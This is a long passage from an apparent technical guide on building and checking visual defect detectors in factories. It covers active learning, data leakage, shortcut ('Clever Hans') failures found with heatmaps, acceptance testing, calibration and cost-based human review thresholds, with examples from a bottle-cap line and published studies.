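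None of these measures helps if the model is confidently wrong. Query by committee offers some protection by using several models, perhaps of different types, and selecting the images on which they disagree. Entropy can measure this disagreement, with shares of the vote in place of probabilities. With five models, a 3–2 split gives an entropy of 0.97, a 4–1 split gives 0.72, and a unanimous vote gives 0. A committee can therefore pick out an image on which confident models disagree, but not one that all five misclassify in the same way.

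### Choosing a useful batch

The 50 caps the model is least sure about may all show the same problem, such as glare from one lamp, in which case labels after the first few add little. In their 2022 plan for Industry 5.0 software, Rožanec and colleagues list three criteria for selecting data. Informativeness is how unsure the model is about an image, or how much labeling it would change the model. Representativeness is how many other images resemble it. Diversity is how widely the selected images are spread over the whole range of images.

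Each criterion fails when used alone. The most uncertain image may show someone's sleeve instead of a cap, the most representative is usually another ordinary good cap, and the most diverse batch may be mostly outliers. A practical compromise is to take the 500 most uncertain images, group them by appearance into 50 clusters, and label the most typical image in each.

### What the shaver experiments found

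Three studies from the STAR group tested active learning on the same 3,518 labelled photographs of shaver logos from Philips. The researchers hid some of the labels and revealed each one when the algorithm selected that photograph.

*Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection of Manufactured Products* (Trajkova, Rožanec and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of choosing images to label, using about 2,800 training images and a pool of 350. The first selected the most uncertain images from the pool, the second used a committee of five models, and the third considered images in a stream, accepting one only if its uncertainty was in the top quarter of those seen so far. The best model, a small neural network, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 with either the pool or the stream method, and the committee reached 0.97.

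The stream rule did as well as the pool rule, which eventually used every image, so most of the labels seem to have been unnecessary. No strategy brought a significant improvement between the first and last quarters of the queries, so after 2,800 labelled images, the next 350 may have added little regardless of how the algorithm chose them. The study did not compare the strategies with random selection.

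The savings were easier to measure in a streaming test reported in *Streaming Machine Learning and Online Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection* (Rožanec, Trajkova and colleagues, 2021). The test used five algorithms that update after each new label, and requested a label only when uncertainty exceeded 0.55.

| Algorithm | Area under ROC curve, all labels | With active learning | Labels saved, mean | Labels saved, median |
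|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.82 | 15% | 2% |
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.69 | 35% | 20% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 0.55 | 0.49 | 75% | 92% |
| Stochastic gradient tree | 0.52 | 0.51 | 20% | 0% |
| Hoeffding tree | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% | 0% |

The mean saving in labels is misleading for every algorithm except the adaptive tree, because a minority of runs with very large savings pull it up. Nearest neighbours, the most accurate algorithm, saved only 2% of the labels in a typical run. The adaptive tree typically saved 92%, but its confidence was useless because it ranked parts slightly worse than chance would. The researchers preferred logistic regression as the best balance of accuracy and effort. That choice is doubtful for inspection, because logistic regression started out less accurate than nearest neighbours and lost much more accuracy.

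A fairer test of selection needs a random baseline, and *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (Rožanec, Bizjak and colleagues, 2022) included one. The researchers began with half the images for training and put three-tenths, about 1,050, in the pool. Averaged over five types of model, the area under the curve during the first quarter of the queries was 0.859 with uncertainty selection and 0.843 with random selection. During the last quarter, the figures were 0.869 and 0.861. The gap was bound to narrow somewhat, because both methods used up the whole pool and finished with the same images. Uncertainty selection improved the models sooner, reaching almost at once the level that random selection reached near the end, but the improvement was small. In a separate study in 2026, researchers correcting an anomaly detector found that random and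 uncertainty-based review worked equally well.

The 2022 study's main result, a saving of 3% to 4% of the labels, came from a different technique, in which the model labelled an image itself when its calibrated probability was at least 0.95 and a person labelled the rest. In the stream-based tests, the model labelled 4% of the images, or 3% when a comparison with known images also had to give the same label. About 97% of these labels were correct. For every 1,000 images, people would label about 40 fewer, and one or two of the model's labels would be wrong. In the pool-based tests the saving was below 1%, and at a threshold of 0.99 there was none.

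### When selection is worth the trouble

The shaver data were in one respect an unfavourable test, because almost a quarter of the images show defects and random selection finds plenty of them. On the cap line only 1% of parts are defective, so 288 random caps would contain about three defects, whereas the 288 caps that the detector flags contain 90. Selecting examples with a model should therefore help much more where defects are rare, provided the first model can already recognise them somewhat.

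The effort each label takes also matters. Trajkova and colleagues note that operators spend several seconds handling, inspecting and labelling each shaver. At five seconds each, a person could label the entire pool of 1,050 images in about an hour and a half, and repeated retraining could easily take an engineer longer. Active learning is easier to justify when labelling a part requires X-raying it, cutting through it or having a senior engineer decide.

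Evidence from other products is thin. None of the three studies included the car air vents from STAR's other industrial partner, Iber-Oleff. According to CORDIS's *People first approach helps build trust in manufacturing AI*, the EU's summary of the project, the Iber-Oleff pilot dealt with AI security and explanations, while active learning was used at a Philips factory. It made inspection there more efficient without raising costs or disrupting the workflow, but this is the project's own account. *An Explainable Active Learning Approach for Enhanced Defect Detection in Manufacturing* (2025) reports substantial but preliminary gains in battery production from combining example selection with explanations and expert feedback.

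### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget. For example, if the inspectors have three days, labelling ends on the third. This is easy to plan for, but the stopping point doesn't depend on how good the model is.

Another common rule is to stop labeling when the results level off. Engineers test the model on a validation set after each batch and stop when several batches in a row have added less than some minimum, such as one percentage point of recall. The validation set must be large enough to detect such a change. With 100 defective caps and a recall of 90%, the sampling error is about 3 points, so a gain of one point could be due to chance. Trajkova's results leveled off, so a plant that saw this would have had little reason to label the last of the 350 images.

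Engineers can also stop labelling when the model's uncertainty is at or below a chosen limit for every image in the pool. Using this rule alone is risky because a bad model can have low uncertainty on every image, as the adaptive tree shows. Under any stopping rule, it is sensible to label one more batch chosen at random from the remaining images. If that batch contains a defect that the model scored low, labelling should continue.

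### Where selective labelling goes wrong

Trajkova and colleagues warn that active learning can miss defective parts when the model wrongly gives them a low defect probability. For example, a detector trained without examples of cracked caps may give one a defect probability of 0.02. The cap then falls near the bottom of every uncertainty ranking, so nobody labels it and the next model learns nothing about cracks. More rounds of selection don't help, because they rely on the same wrong scores.

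The remedy is to choose some of each batch without using those scores. Inspectors can add parts from customer returns and the rework bench, and an anomaly-detection model can flag caps that look unusual. A share of each batch should also be random, though random selection alone is a slow way to find rare defects. If one cap in 1,000 is cracked and inspectors label 20 random caps a day, they will take 50 days on average to find the first cracked one.

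Uncertainty selection also gives inspectors the images they label worst, since caps that are borderline for the model are often borderline for people. Suppose inspectors mislabel 1% of clear caps and 20% of borderline ones. About 3% of the labels will be wrong in a random batch that is 10% borderline, compared with about 16% in a selected batch that is 80% borderline. The shaver experiments could not show this effect because their labels came from a finished dataset, and Rožanec and colleagues explicitly assumed in 2022 that the human labeller was ideal.

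Selected images therefore need double labelling and an adjudicator more than random ones do, and images whose labels nobody can settle should stay out of the training set. Double labelling can cancel out the work that active learning saves. If active learning cuts the number of images from 100 to 65, labelling each of them twice takes 130 labels, compared with 100 for labelling the full set once.

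Finally, a selected sample makes a bad test set because its mix of parts differs from the production line's. Defects collected on purpose have the same problem. It is better to set aside a random test set before selection begins and never take queries from it, as the shaver studies did.

If a plant has only selected data, it can sometimes correct for the selection by weighting. An image that had probability *q* of being chosen counts as 1/*q* images. Suppose inspectors label the 300 most uncertain caps out of 10,000 and find 60 defects, then label a random 97 of the other 9,700 and find one. The raw defect rate is 61 out of 397, or 15%. But each of the 97 random caps represents 100 caps, so the weighted estimate is 160 defects in 10,000, or 1.6%. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on a single defect. Without the random caps, the plant could not estimate the overall rate, because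 weighting cannot correct for images that had no chance of being selected.

### Making defects to label

If the pool has no images of a defect, engineers can't select any for labeling, so they sometimes create them. The simplest way is to copy a scratch from one photograph and paste it onto a good cap in another. Engineers can also use a generative adversarial network, which trains two models against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Newer image generators can produce an image of a defect from a written description.

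People still have to check the synthetic images. A moulding engineer can reject a flow line that runs in a direction the plastic could never have taken. Inspectors should also label the finished picture rather than copy the instruction that produced it, because a "faint flow line" may turn out faint enough to pass. A detector trained on pasted defects may learn to recognise the blurred edge of the patch. Pasting patches of clean surface onto good caps in the same way makes that edge useless as a clue. Whatever the method, the test set should contain only real photographs, since a detector can do very well on synthetic scratches and still miss real ones.

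### When a model labels first

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can propose labels before a plant has trained its own detector. They can work from a written description of a defect, with or without a few example images. *Autonomous Defect Classification in Manufacturing* (Dinh, 2026) proposes such a model for automated optical inspection.

*ADClaw* (2026) gives an idea of how reliable these labels are. The system compares a part with images of normal ones, forms hypotheses about possible defects, and tests them with visual tools. It scored 75% on judging whether a part had an anomaly. Without the hypothesis step, it scored 71%. If a model were right about 75% of both good and defective caps, it would correctly label 75 of the 100 defective caps in a day's production but also call 2,475 of the 9,900 good ones defective, so only about 3% of its "defective" labels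 would be right. A model with the plant's own defect catalogue and boundary samples may do much better, but the plant has to measure that before it relies on the labels.

When a model labels the images first, inspectors set the categories, settle doubtful cases and measure the model's errors instead of labelling every image. However, inspectors may approve the model's mistakes, because a person who sees "good" already filled in is inclined to leave it there. The wrong label then enters the training set, where the next model learns it and may propose it with more confidence.

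To estimate how often reviewers accept wrong labels, inspectors can label a random sample without seeing the model's proposed labels. Suppose they disagree with the model on 8% of those images, but change only 3% of its labels in normal review. If the blind labels are right, about 5% of the labels are mistakes that reviewers let through. A random sample of 500 caps would contain only about five defects, too few to estimate how many defective caps the model labels as good. The plant should therefore add suspicious caps from other sources, such as those flagged by an anomaly detector, and weight the results to account for how the caps were chosen.

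## Finding a badly trained model before it is used

A detector can be trained badly even if every label is correct. Engineers look for four failures in particular, each with a different sign.

| Failure | What has gone wrong | How a person can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | The model has not learned the pattern | Poor scores even on the training images |
| Overfitting | The model has memorised details of the training images | Good scores on training images, much worse ones on validation images |
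| Leakage | Information about the test images has got into the training | Excellent test scores that fall on parts from a new batch |
| Shortcut | The model relies on something that merely accompanies the defect, such as a shadow | Good test scores, but a heatmap with its hot region away from the defect, or scores that change when the shadow moves |

Underfitting and overfitting show up in ordinary scores. Leakage and shortcuts are more dangerous because they can give a bad model an excellent test score.

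### Training and validation curves

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. A common loss for one image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Engineers plot the average loss on the training and validation sets after each epoch, which is one pass through all the training images. For a set that is half defects, the curves might look like this (the figures are invented):

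| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

After one epoch the model underfits. The training and validation losses are both close to 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every image a probability of 0.5. Both then fall until epoch 15. After that the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, so the model is memorising the training images. By epoch 50 it typically gives the right label a probability of 99% on training images but only 66% on validation images. The easiest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version from epoch 15, but more varied photographs usually help more.

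If both curves had levelled off at 0.45, more epochs would not help. The model might be too simple, or too many labels might be wrong. Shrinking the image might also have removed the defect, since many models take pictures only 224 pixels wide. If a 40 mm cap fills the frame, each pixel covers about 0.18 mm, and a flow line 0.05 mm wide may vanish. An inspector who knows no machine learning can check this by looking for the flow line in the shrunken image.

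A low loss is weak evidence of a good model when defects are rare. On a validation set with 1% defects, a model that gives every cap a defect probability of 0.01 has a loss of only 0.056, even though it cannot distinguish good caps from bad ones. Recall is therefore worth plotting as well.

### Near-identical images in both sets

Suppose a plant photographs each of 200 caps five times as it turns under the camera, then randomly assigns 800 of the 1,000 photographs to the training set and the other 200 to the test set. For 99.8% of the test photographs, the training set contains at least one other picture of the same cap. If the model has memorised individual caps, it might correctly classify 99% of photographs of caps it has seen but only 80% of photographs of new ones. The test accuracy would still be 99%. The validation curve would not reveal the problem either, because the training set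 would also contain nearly identical pictures to those in the validation set.

Splitting the photographs by cap fixes this, putting all those of 160 caps in the training set and all those of the other 40 in the test set. The score then drops to 80%, which is the model's accuracy on caps it has not seen. Caps from the same batch can also be nearly identical, so splitting by batch is safer.

Leakage can also happen in less obvious ways. Engineers may make rotated or brightened copies of images before splitting them into training and test sets, or cut a scratch out of a test photograph to make synthetic training defects. They may also choose the threshold that works best on the test set. This practice is common in anomaly detection research and makes results look better than a plant could achieve.

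To look for leakage, an engineer can have a program find the most similar training image for each test image, then view the closest 50 pairs. Someone who handles the parts every day will quickly notice when both images in a pair show the same cap with the same speck of dust.

### Testing by batch, machine and defect type

A single recall figure can hide a whole type of defect that the detector misses. In this invented test, the overall recall is a respectable 90%:

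| Defect | In the test set | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow lines | 60 | 58 | 97% | 88% to over 99% |
| Marks | 30 | 28 | 93% | 78% to 99% |
| Cracks | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12% to 74% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

The intervals are wide because the test is small. If the detector had caught 9 of the 10 cracks, the interval would still run from about 55% to over 99%. A detector that finds only 55% of cracks has about a 2.5% chance of catching at least 9 out of 10, so this result would not firmly rule out a detector that misses nearly half of them.

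An engineer can work out in advance how many defects a test needs. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, a detector must catch 29 out of 29 defects, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. With one miss allowed, the test needs 46 defects, and with two it needs 61. The smallest test is the most likely to reject a good detector. A detector with a true recall of 97% would fail it more often than not.

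These calculations assume that defects are independent. Twenty-nine flow lines from one badly set mould may all look alike, in which case catching them all is closer to one success than to 29. The test set should include defects from as many batches as possible. A stricter test is to train the model on all machines but one, test it on that one, and repeat for each machine. This matters because scores on Bauer's gearbox images fell sharply for a type of component that the models had never seen.

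Accuracy can also be broken down by data source. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a classifier to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays from two collections. Its accuracy, averaged over sick and healthy patients, was 88.6%. It classified every test image from one collection correctly, but its accuracy on the other was 75.2%, and it classified 40% of the healthy patients there as sick. The underlying image model treated X-rays as similar because they had similar text annotations.

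### How a heatmap can expose a shortcut

Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintended cues in its handler's posture and expression.

A cap plant could easily create such a cue. Suppose engineers photograph good caps on the line's white belt and most defective ones on a grey tray at the rework bench. The tray then predicts the label in the training set and, after a random split, in the test set too. Recall on the test set looks excellent, but the model may miss defective caps on the line, where they all lie on the white belt.

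Heatmaps can reveal the problem if people use them systematically:

1. A domain expert outlines the defect on about 50 photographs before seeing any heatmap. People who see the heatmap first may talk themselves into agreeing with it.
2. An engineer overlays the heatmaps and works out what share of the heat falls inside the outlines. The sample should include images that the model classified correctly, since a shortcut produces right answers.
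3. They look at where the rest of the heat lies and whether the same thing keeps turning up, such as the edge of a tray.
4. They change only that thing and see whether the result changes. For example, they photograph good caps on the grey tray.

The last step matters most, because a heatmap can only suggest that a model relies on a shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a "spurious score" for this step. Among images that the model does not put in a given class, it is the share that switch to that class when the suspect feature is added. If a detector passes 100 good caps on the belt and flags 60 of them on the tray, its spurious score for the tray is 0.60. In the paper's experiments, a model counted as reliant on a shortcut if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1. A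 plant should set a stricter limit for normal, because a score of 0.1 would still mean ten extra false alarms per 100 good caps.

Published heatmaps of factory parts often suggest that the model was trained well. Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, applied several heatmap methods to cast pump impellers and metal surfaces, and concluded that the models' results depended on physically meaningful defect features. The researchers interpreted the heatmaps themselves, and did not measure their quality numerically or study users. Their work illustrates what a sound model should look like, but a plant can't use it to estimate how often heatmaps would reveal a badly trained one.

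### A detector that missed more defects when the images improved

Kauffmann and colleagues also found a shortcut in industrial inspection. They used MVTec AD, a public collection of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials. Its training images show no defects. Their deliberately simple anomaly detector, D2Neighbors, shrinks each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and measures how much its pixels differ from those of the most similar normal images. It treats a large difference as an anomaly. It did surprisingly well on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, with F1 scores above 0.9, and the researchers kept those five categories for the analysis.

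The ordinary heatmaps looked mostly right, so an inspector looking at one would probably have approved this detector. Much of each anomaly score came from the real defect, but some came from empty background. The researchers split the scores by level of detail and traced the background part to high frequencies, meaning tiny differences between neighbouring pixels.

To test the suspicion, they changed the software that shrinks the photographs. The original method picks pixels, which leaves jagged detail, while the replacement smooths the transitions between them. The pictures improved, but the detector's miss rate rose from 4% to 26%. On the cap line, 26 defective caps would get through each day instead of 4.

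| Detector | F1, original resizing | F1, smoother resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with added blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with added blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Smoothing removed the fine detail that had been raising the anomaly scores, so the scores of many defects fell below the threshold. Blurring every image slightly before it reached the detector fixed this by stopping the model from using that detail. Lowering the threshold might also have recovered some of the missed defects, but only after someone had noticed them.

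The change was simulated, and the results are averages over five categories chosen because the simple detector did well on them, so the 26% does not predict the effect at another plant. But a software update could plausibly change the resizing method, and a test set processed with the old software would not reveal the problem. The research later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work.

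Shortcuts seem to be common in anomaly detection models. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heatmaps with outlines of the true anomalies and found that every detector it examined sometimes relied on the wrong features, each in a different way. Combining several detectors reduced the problem.

A plant's detector can also inherit a shortcut from the ready-made image model it is built on. Kauffmann and colleagues found that the widely used model CLIP rated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a text logo in the corner. The accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers added the logo to every image. After they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on the same images returned to 85.0%. A factory whose photographs carry a printed time stamp or machine number should run a similar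 test.

### Marking the wrong reasons

Once somebody has found a shortcut, the simplest cure is to change the photographs. If the plant photographs good and defective caps on the same belt, the tray no longer predicts anything. Sometimes that is impossible, for instance because the defective parts have gone to scrap. Explanatory interactive learning offers another way:

1. The model classifies an image and shows which regions influenced the result.
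2. A domain expert corrects the label if it is wrong, and marks any region that should not have mattered.
3. Engineers retrain the model with a loss that penalises it for relying on the marked regions.
4. The expert checks new explanations, and the cycle repeats.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty of this kind. It adds the following term to the ordinary loss:

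added loss = λ Σₙ Σᵢ [ *A*ₙᵢ · ∂(Σₖ ln *ŷ*ₙₖ) / ∂*x*ₙᵢ ]²

Here *x*ₙᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i* in image *n*, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class *k*. The derivative measures how strongly a small change in that pixel would affect the model's output. *A*ₙᵢ is 1 if the expert marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to marked pixels. Engineers choose λ, the weight of the penalty.

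For example, the model might correctly give a cap a defect probability *p* of 0.9, for an ordinary loss of 0.11. With two classes, the derivative equals (1 − 2*p*) times the sensitivity of the model's log-odds to the pixel. If the sensitivity to one tray pixel is 0.5, the derivative is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4, and its square is 0.16. With λ = 10, that pixel adds 1.6 to the loss, far more than the 0.11 from classification. If training reduces the sensitivity to 0.05, the penalty falls to 0.016. A pixel on the cap with the same sensitivity adds no penalty, because nobody marked it.

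Ross and colleagues reported that models trained this way generalised much better when conditions differed between training and test. The method is practical on a line where every cap sits in the same position, because one mask covers all the images. If the parts move around, someone has to mark each image or set up automatic tracking of the background. The penalty does not teach the model what a flow line looks like. The model may stop using the tray and rely on a reflection from the bench lamp instead, so the expert has to check it again after retraining. If λ is too high, the model may ignore the marked pixels but classify badly.

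Ross and colleagues also used the penalty without expert marks to produce several classifiers that reach their decisions in different ways. This would suit a plant where nobody knows what the shortcut is. An engineer could show an inspector the heatmaps of several models and ask which one uses the right part of the cap. *An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control* (Müller, 2022) proposes a different design for factories, in which an image model works with a program that learns logical rules, and users can give feedback on the results.

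### Do people notice a shortcut they do not expect?

People can mark a wrong reason only if they notice it. In the tray example the reader knows the answer in advance, and so do researchers who demonstrate heatmaps on shortcuts they planted themselves. Adebayo and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the user does not know the shortcut in advance. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial cue (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to a single class. They then compared these models with normal ones using heatmaps, scores for concepts that the user names (such as "tag"), and lists of the most influential training images.

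Heatmaps revealed the text tag when the researchers knew to look for it. On the hand X-rays, they scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap of the tag, on a scale where two random images score close to 0. But normal models, which did not use the tag, produced heatmaps that scored 0.46 to 0.61 when the tag was in the picture, so an engineer could easily have rejected a sound model. No heatmap method reliably revealed the blurred background. When the researchers looked only at images without the cue, the explanations did not reliably distinguish a defective model from a normal one.

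They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
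|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut model. Among people without a warning, heatmaps lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods worked for this group, which is slightly too pessimistic, because an undecided engineer in a factory can ask for another test. But a rating of 3 is not a rejection, and a plant that relied on heatmaps alone could well install the model.

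The results may not apply directly to inspectors. An inspector who has examined caps for ten years knows where a flow line should be better than most people know what distinguishes two breeds of terrier. Plant staff can also look at their own training photographs, where the cue is present, instead of only at images without it. But inspectors may know little about cameras and resizing software, and they could not see the fine-detail shortcut in D2Neighbors.

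Later research has not settled the matter. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to the pessimistic result by arguing that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation. However, the score evaluates the explanation method, and a person looking at the picture may miss useful information that the method provides.

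*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did test people, though not on shortcuts. Participants saw explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct and tried to predict an AI's decisions, with feedback on 20 practice trials. With fully correct explanations, the group was reliably better than chance by the seventh trial. In the other three groups, average accuracy was never clearly above chance during practice. If the same holds for heatmaps on a factory floor, a mostly correct heatmap may be of little use for learning how a detector works. Neither study repeated Adebayo's experiment with people judging a defective model. An experiment with quality inspectors would be more useful to a plant than either study.

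### Letting domain experts run the tests

In many factories, the people who could recognise when a model relies on a wrong reason never see it before it reaches the line. Some pilot projects divide the work more deliberately. On the portal of EFFRA, a European association for manufacturing research, the company Kolektor describes a process in which an expert labels the images, a data scientist trains the model, and the new version is evaluated before it goes into production. Operators can inspect the datasets and follow the training.

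knowlEdge, an EU-funded project that began in 2021, went further and built software to let domain experts do much of this themselves. As Alberti, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Lifecycle Zero-Touch Orchestration*, an expert starts by choosing a dataset and a task. The software recommends algorithms based on how they did on similar problems, then trains the model. The expert tries different settings and sees the results on a chart. If the model has marked a reading as an outlier, the expert can accept the result, reject it or adapt it. A correction goes into a store of verified answers for retraining.

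The expert can also try the model on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the machines and processes, before it affects real production. This suits the project's dairy partner, Parmalat, which wanted better production schedules. Testing a schedule in simulation can show that it would leave a packaging line idle, and the test wastes no milk. A digital twin would help less with inspection photographs, since it shows only the glare and dirt that somebody thought to include. An expert who tries many settings and keeps the best-looking result still needs a final test on data that was not used to train the model or choose its settings.

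Alberti and colleagues describe the framework but not the results of the pilots at Parmalat, the car-parts maker Kautex and the gearbox maker Bonfiglioli. They give no figures for how many bad models the experts caught, how long the tests took or how the experts compared with data scientists, and they leave to future research whether people with less technical skill need more training. The project did plan measurements. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the work up to June 2022, mentions an evaluation of user satisfaction and the effects of AI, and CORDIS's list of knowlEdge project documents includes a final assessment of the effects at the pilot sites. Such an assessment could show that production improved, but measuring how well experts detect bad models would require giving them some models with known faults and counting how many they reject.

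### A worked acceptance check

A quality engineer can run a useful acceptance test without special software. Suppose the cap plant has four moulding machines and a new detector. The figures below are invented.

1. **Set the limits before anybody sees a score.** The engineer requires a recall of at least 90%, shown with 95% confidence, and false alarms on no more than 3% of good caps. No machine or type of defect may fail clearly.
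2. **Freeze the system.** This includes the model, threshold, lamp, camera settings and the software that resizes the images. Changing any of them later means repeating the test.
3. **Collect new parts.** The engineer takes 2,000 random caps from batches made after the last training photograph, and inspectors find 20 defects among them. The engineer adds 100 defective caps from the rework bench and customer returns, and photographs everything on the line's own belt. Two inspectors label each cap separately, and an adjudicator settles disputes. At five seconds a cap, the labelling takes about six hours of inspectors' time.
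4. **Look for leakage.** The engineer views the test images that most resemble training images and removes any cap that appears in both sets.
5. **Count the errors.** With 120 defects, the detector may miss at most six. A detector with a true recall of exactly 90% would pass this test only about 4% of the time, while one with a recall of 97% would pass 93% of the time.
6. **Break the results down** by machine and defect type.
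7. **Test for shortcuts.** An inspector outlines the defects on 50 images and compares them with the heatmaps. The engineer photographs 100 good caps on the rework tray, and runs all the test images through a second resizing method.

The detector catches 115 of the 120 defects, which is enough. It flags 38 of the 1,980 good caps, or 1.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.4% to 2.6%, so false alarms are within the limit too. On the tray it flags 3 of the 100 good caps, close to its usual rate, and with the second resizing method it misses 6 defects instead of 5. But the breakdown shows a problem:

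| Defect | Machine 3 | Machines 1, 2 and 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow lines | 14 of 14 | 45 of 46 | 59 of 60 |
| Marks | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 40 of 40 |
| Cracks | 1 of 5 | 15 of 15 | 16 of 20 |

If the detector caught 90% of the cracks from machine 3, it would catch one or none out of five only about once in 2,000 tests. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, even with only five cracks and after allowing for the twelve combinations of machine and defect. Catching all five would have been weak evidence that the detector works well, because a true recall of 48% would still lie within the confidence interval.

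The inspector sees that each of the four missed cracks runs through a bright reflection. This reflection appears only on caps from machine 3 because its mould leaves a glossier surface. Moving the lamp may solve the problem, but it would change the images from the other machines and require a new test. The engineer therefore accepts the detector for machines 1, 2 and 4 and keeps manual inspection for machine 3. The data team collects more cracked caps from that machine and retrains the model. The next test needs new caps because the team has used the results of this one to decide what the model should learn.

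## Watching and correcting a model in use

Once a detector is running, the plant has to decide which caps a person should still check. In the STAR loop, a person checks the caps that score between two thresholds. The best thresholds depend on what each mistake costs and how good the reviewer is. Engineers can calculate them only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that a score of 0.10 means a 10% chance of a defect.

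### Making scores mean what they say

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. To check, engineers sort labelled caps into bins by score, then compare the average score in each bin with the share of caps that are defective. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of caps in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) · |*o*_b − *s*_b|

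Here *n*_b is the number of caps in bin *b*, *N* the total number of caps, *o*_b the share that are defective and *s*_b the average score. With invented figures for one day's production:

| Score | Caps | Average score | Defective caps | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 9,600 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 to 0.50 | 300 | 0.05 | 30 | 10% |
| Above 0.50 | 100 | 0.90 | 60 | 60% |

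Only 60% of the caps with an average score of 0.90 are defective, so a plant that scrapped them all would throw away 40 good ones, even though the expected calibration error (ECE) is an excellent 0.0045. Rožanec and colleagues note that ECE is less informative when a few bins contain most of the data, which is always the case when defects are rare. It is better to look at the individual bins.

A common repair is Platt scaling, which the same researchers used on the shaver logos. It converts a score *f* into a probability:

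*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*Af* + *B*))

Engineers fit *A* and *B* to labelled images that the model did not train on. With *A* = −4 and *B* = 3.2, for example, a score of 0.90 becomes a probability of 0.60. The images should be a random sample from the line. If half of them show defects but only 1% of caps on the line are defective, a cap that gets a probability of 0.50 would have only a 1% chance of being defective.

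Poor calibration can also waste reviewers' time. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a classifier for surface defects that sent an image to a person if its confidence was below 0.90 or its top two classes were within 0.10 of each other. It sent 237 of the 270 test images (88%), including both that it had misclassified. But it had correctly classified all 223 images with a confidence between 0.60 and 0.90. A calibrated model with the same scores would have got at least 22 of those wrong, so the scores were too low. Recalibrating them would probably have removed most of the reviews.

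### Working out the review band

Suppose an escaped defect costs the plant 50 euros, scrapping a good cap costs 2 euros and a review costs 0.50 euros. For a cap with defect probability *p*, the average costs are:

- pass it: 50*p*
- scrap it: 2(1 − *p*)
- send it to a reviewer who never makes mistakes: 0.50

If nobody is available to review, the plant should scrap the cap when 2(1 − *p*) is less than 50*p*, which means when *p* is above 2/52, or about 0.038. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) gives the same threshold in general form, as the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs.

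If the reviewer makes no mistakes, reviewing a cap costs less than passing it when 0.50 < 50*p*, which means *p* is above 0.01. Reviewing costs less than scrapping when 0.50 < 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* is below 0.75. The reviewer should therefore see every cap with *p* between 0.01 and 0.75.

Chow's rule, from 1970, is the classic statistical version. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the rule sends a case to a person when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of a review relative to that of an error. This band is symmetrical because the rule treats both kinds of error as equally costly. At the cap plant, an escape costs 25 times as much as a scrapped good cap, so the band is lopsided.

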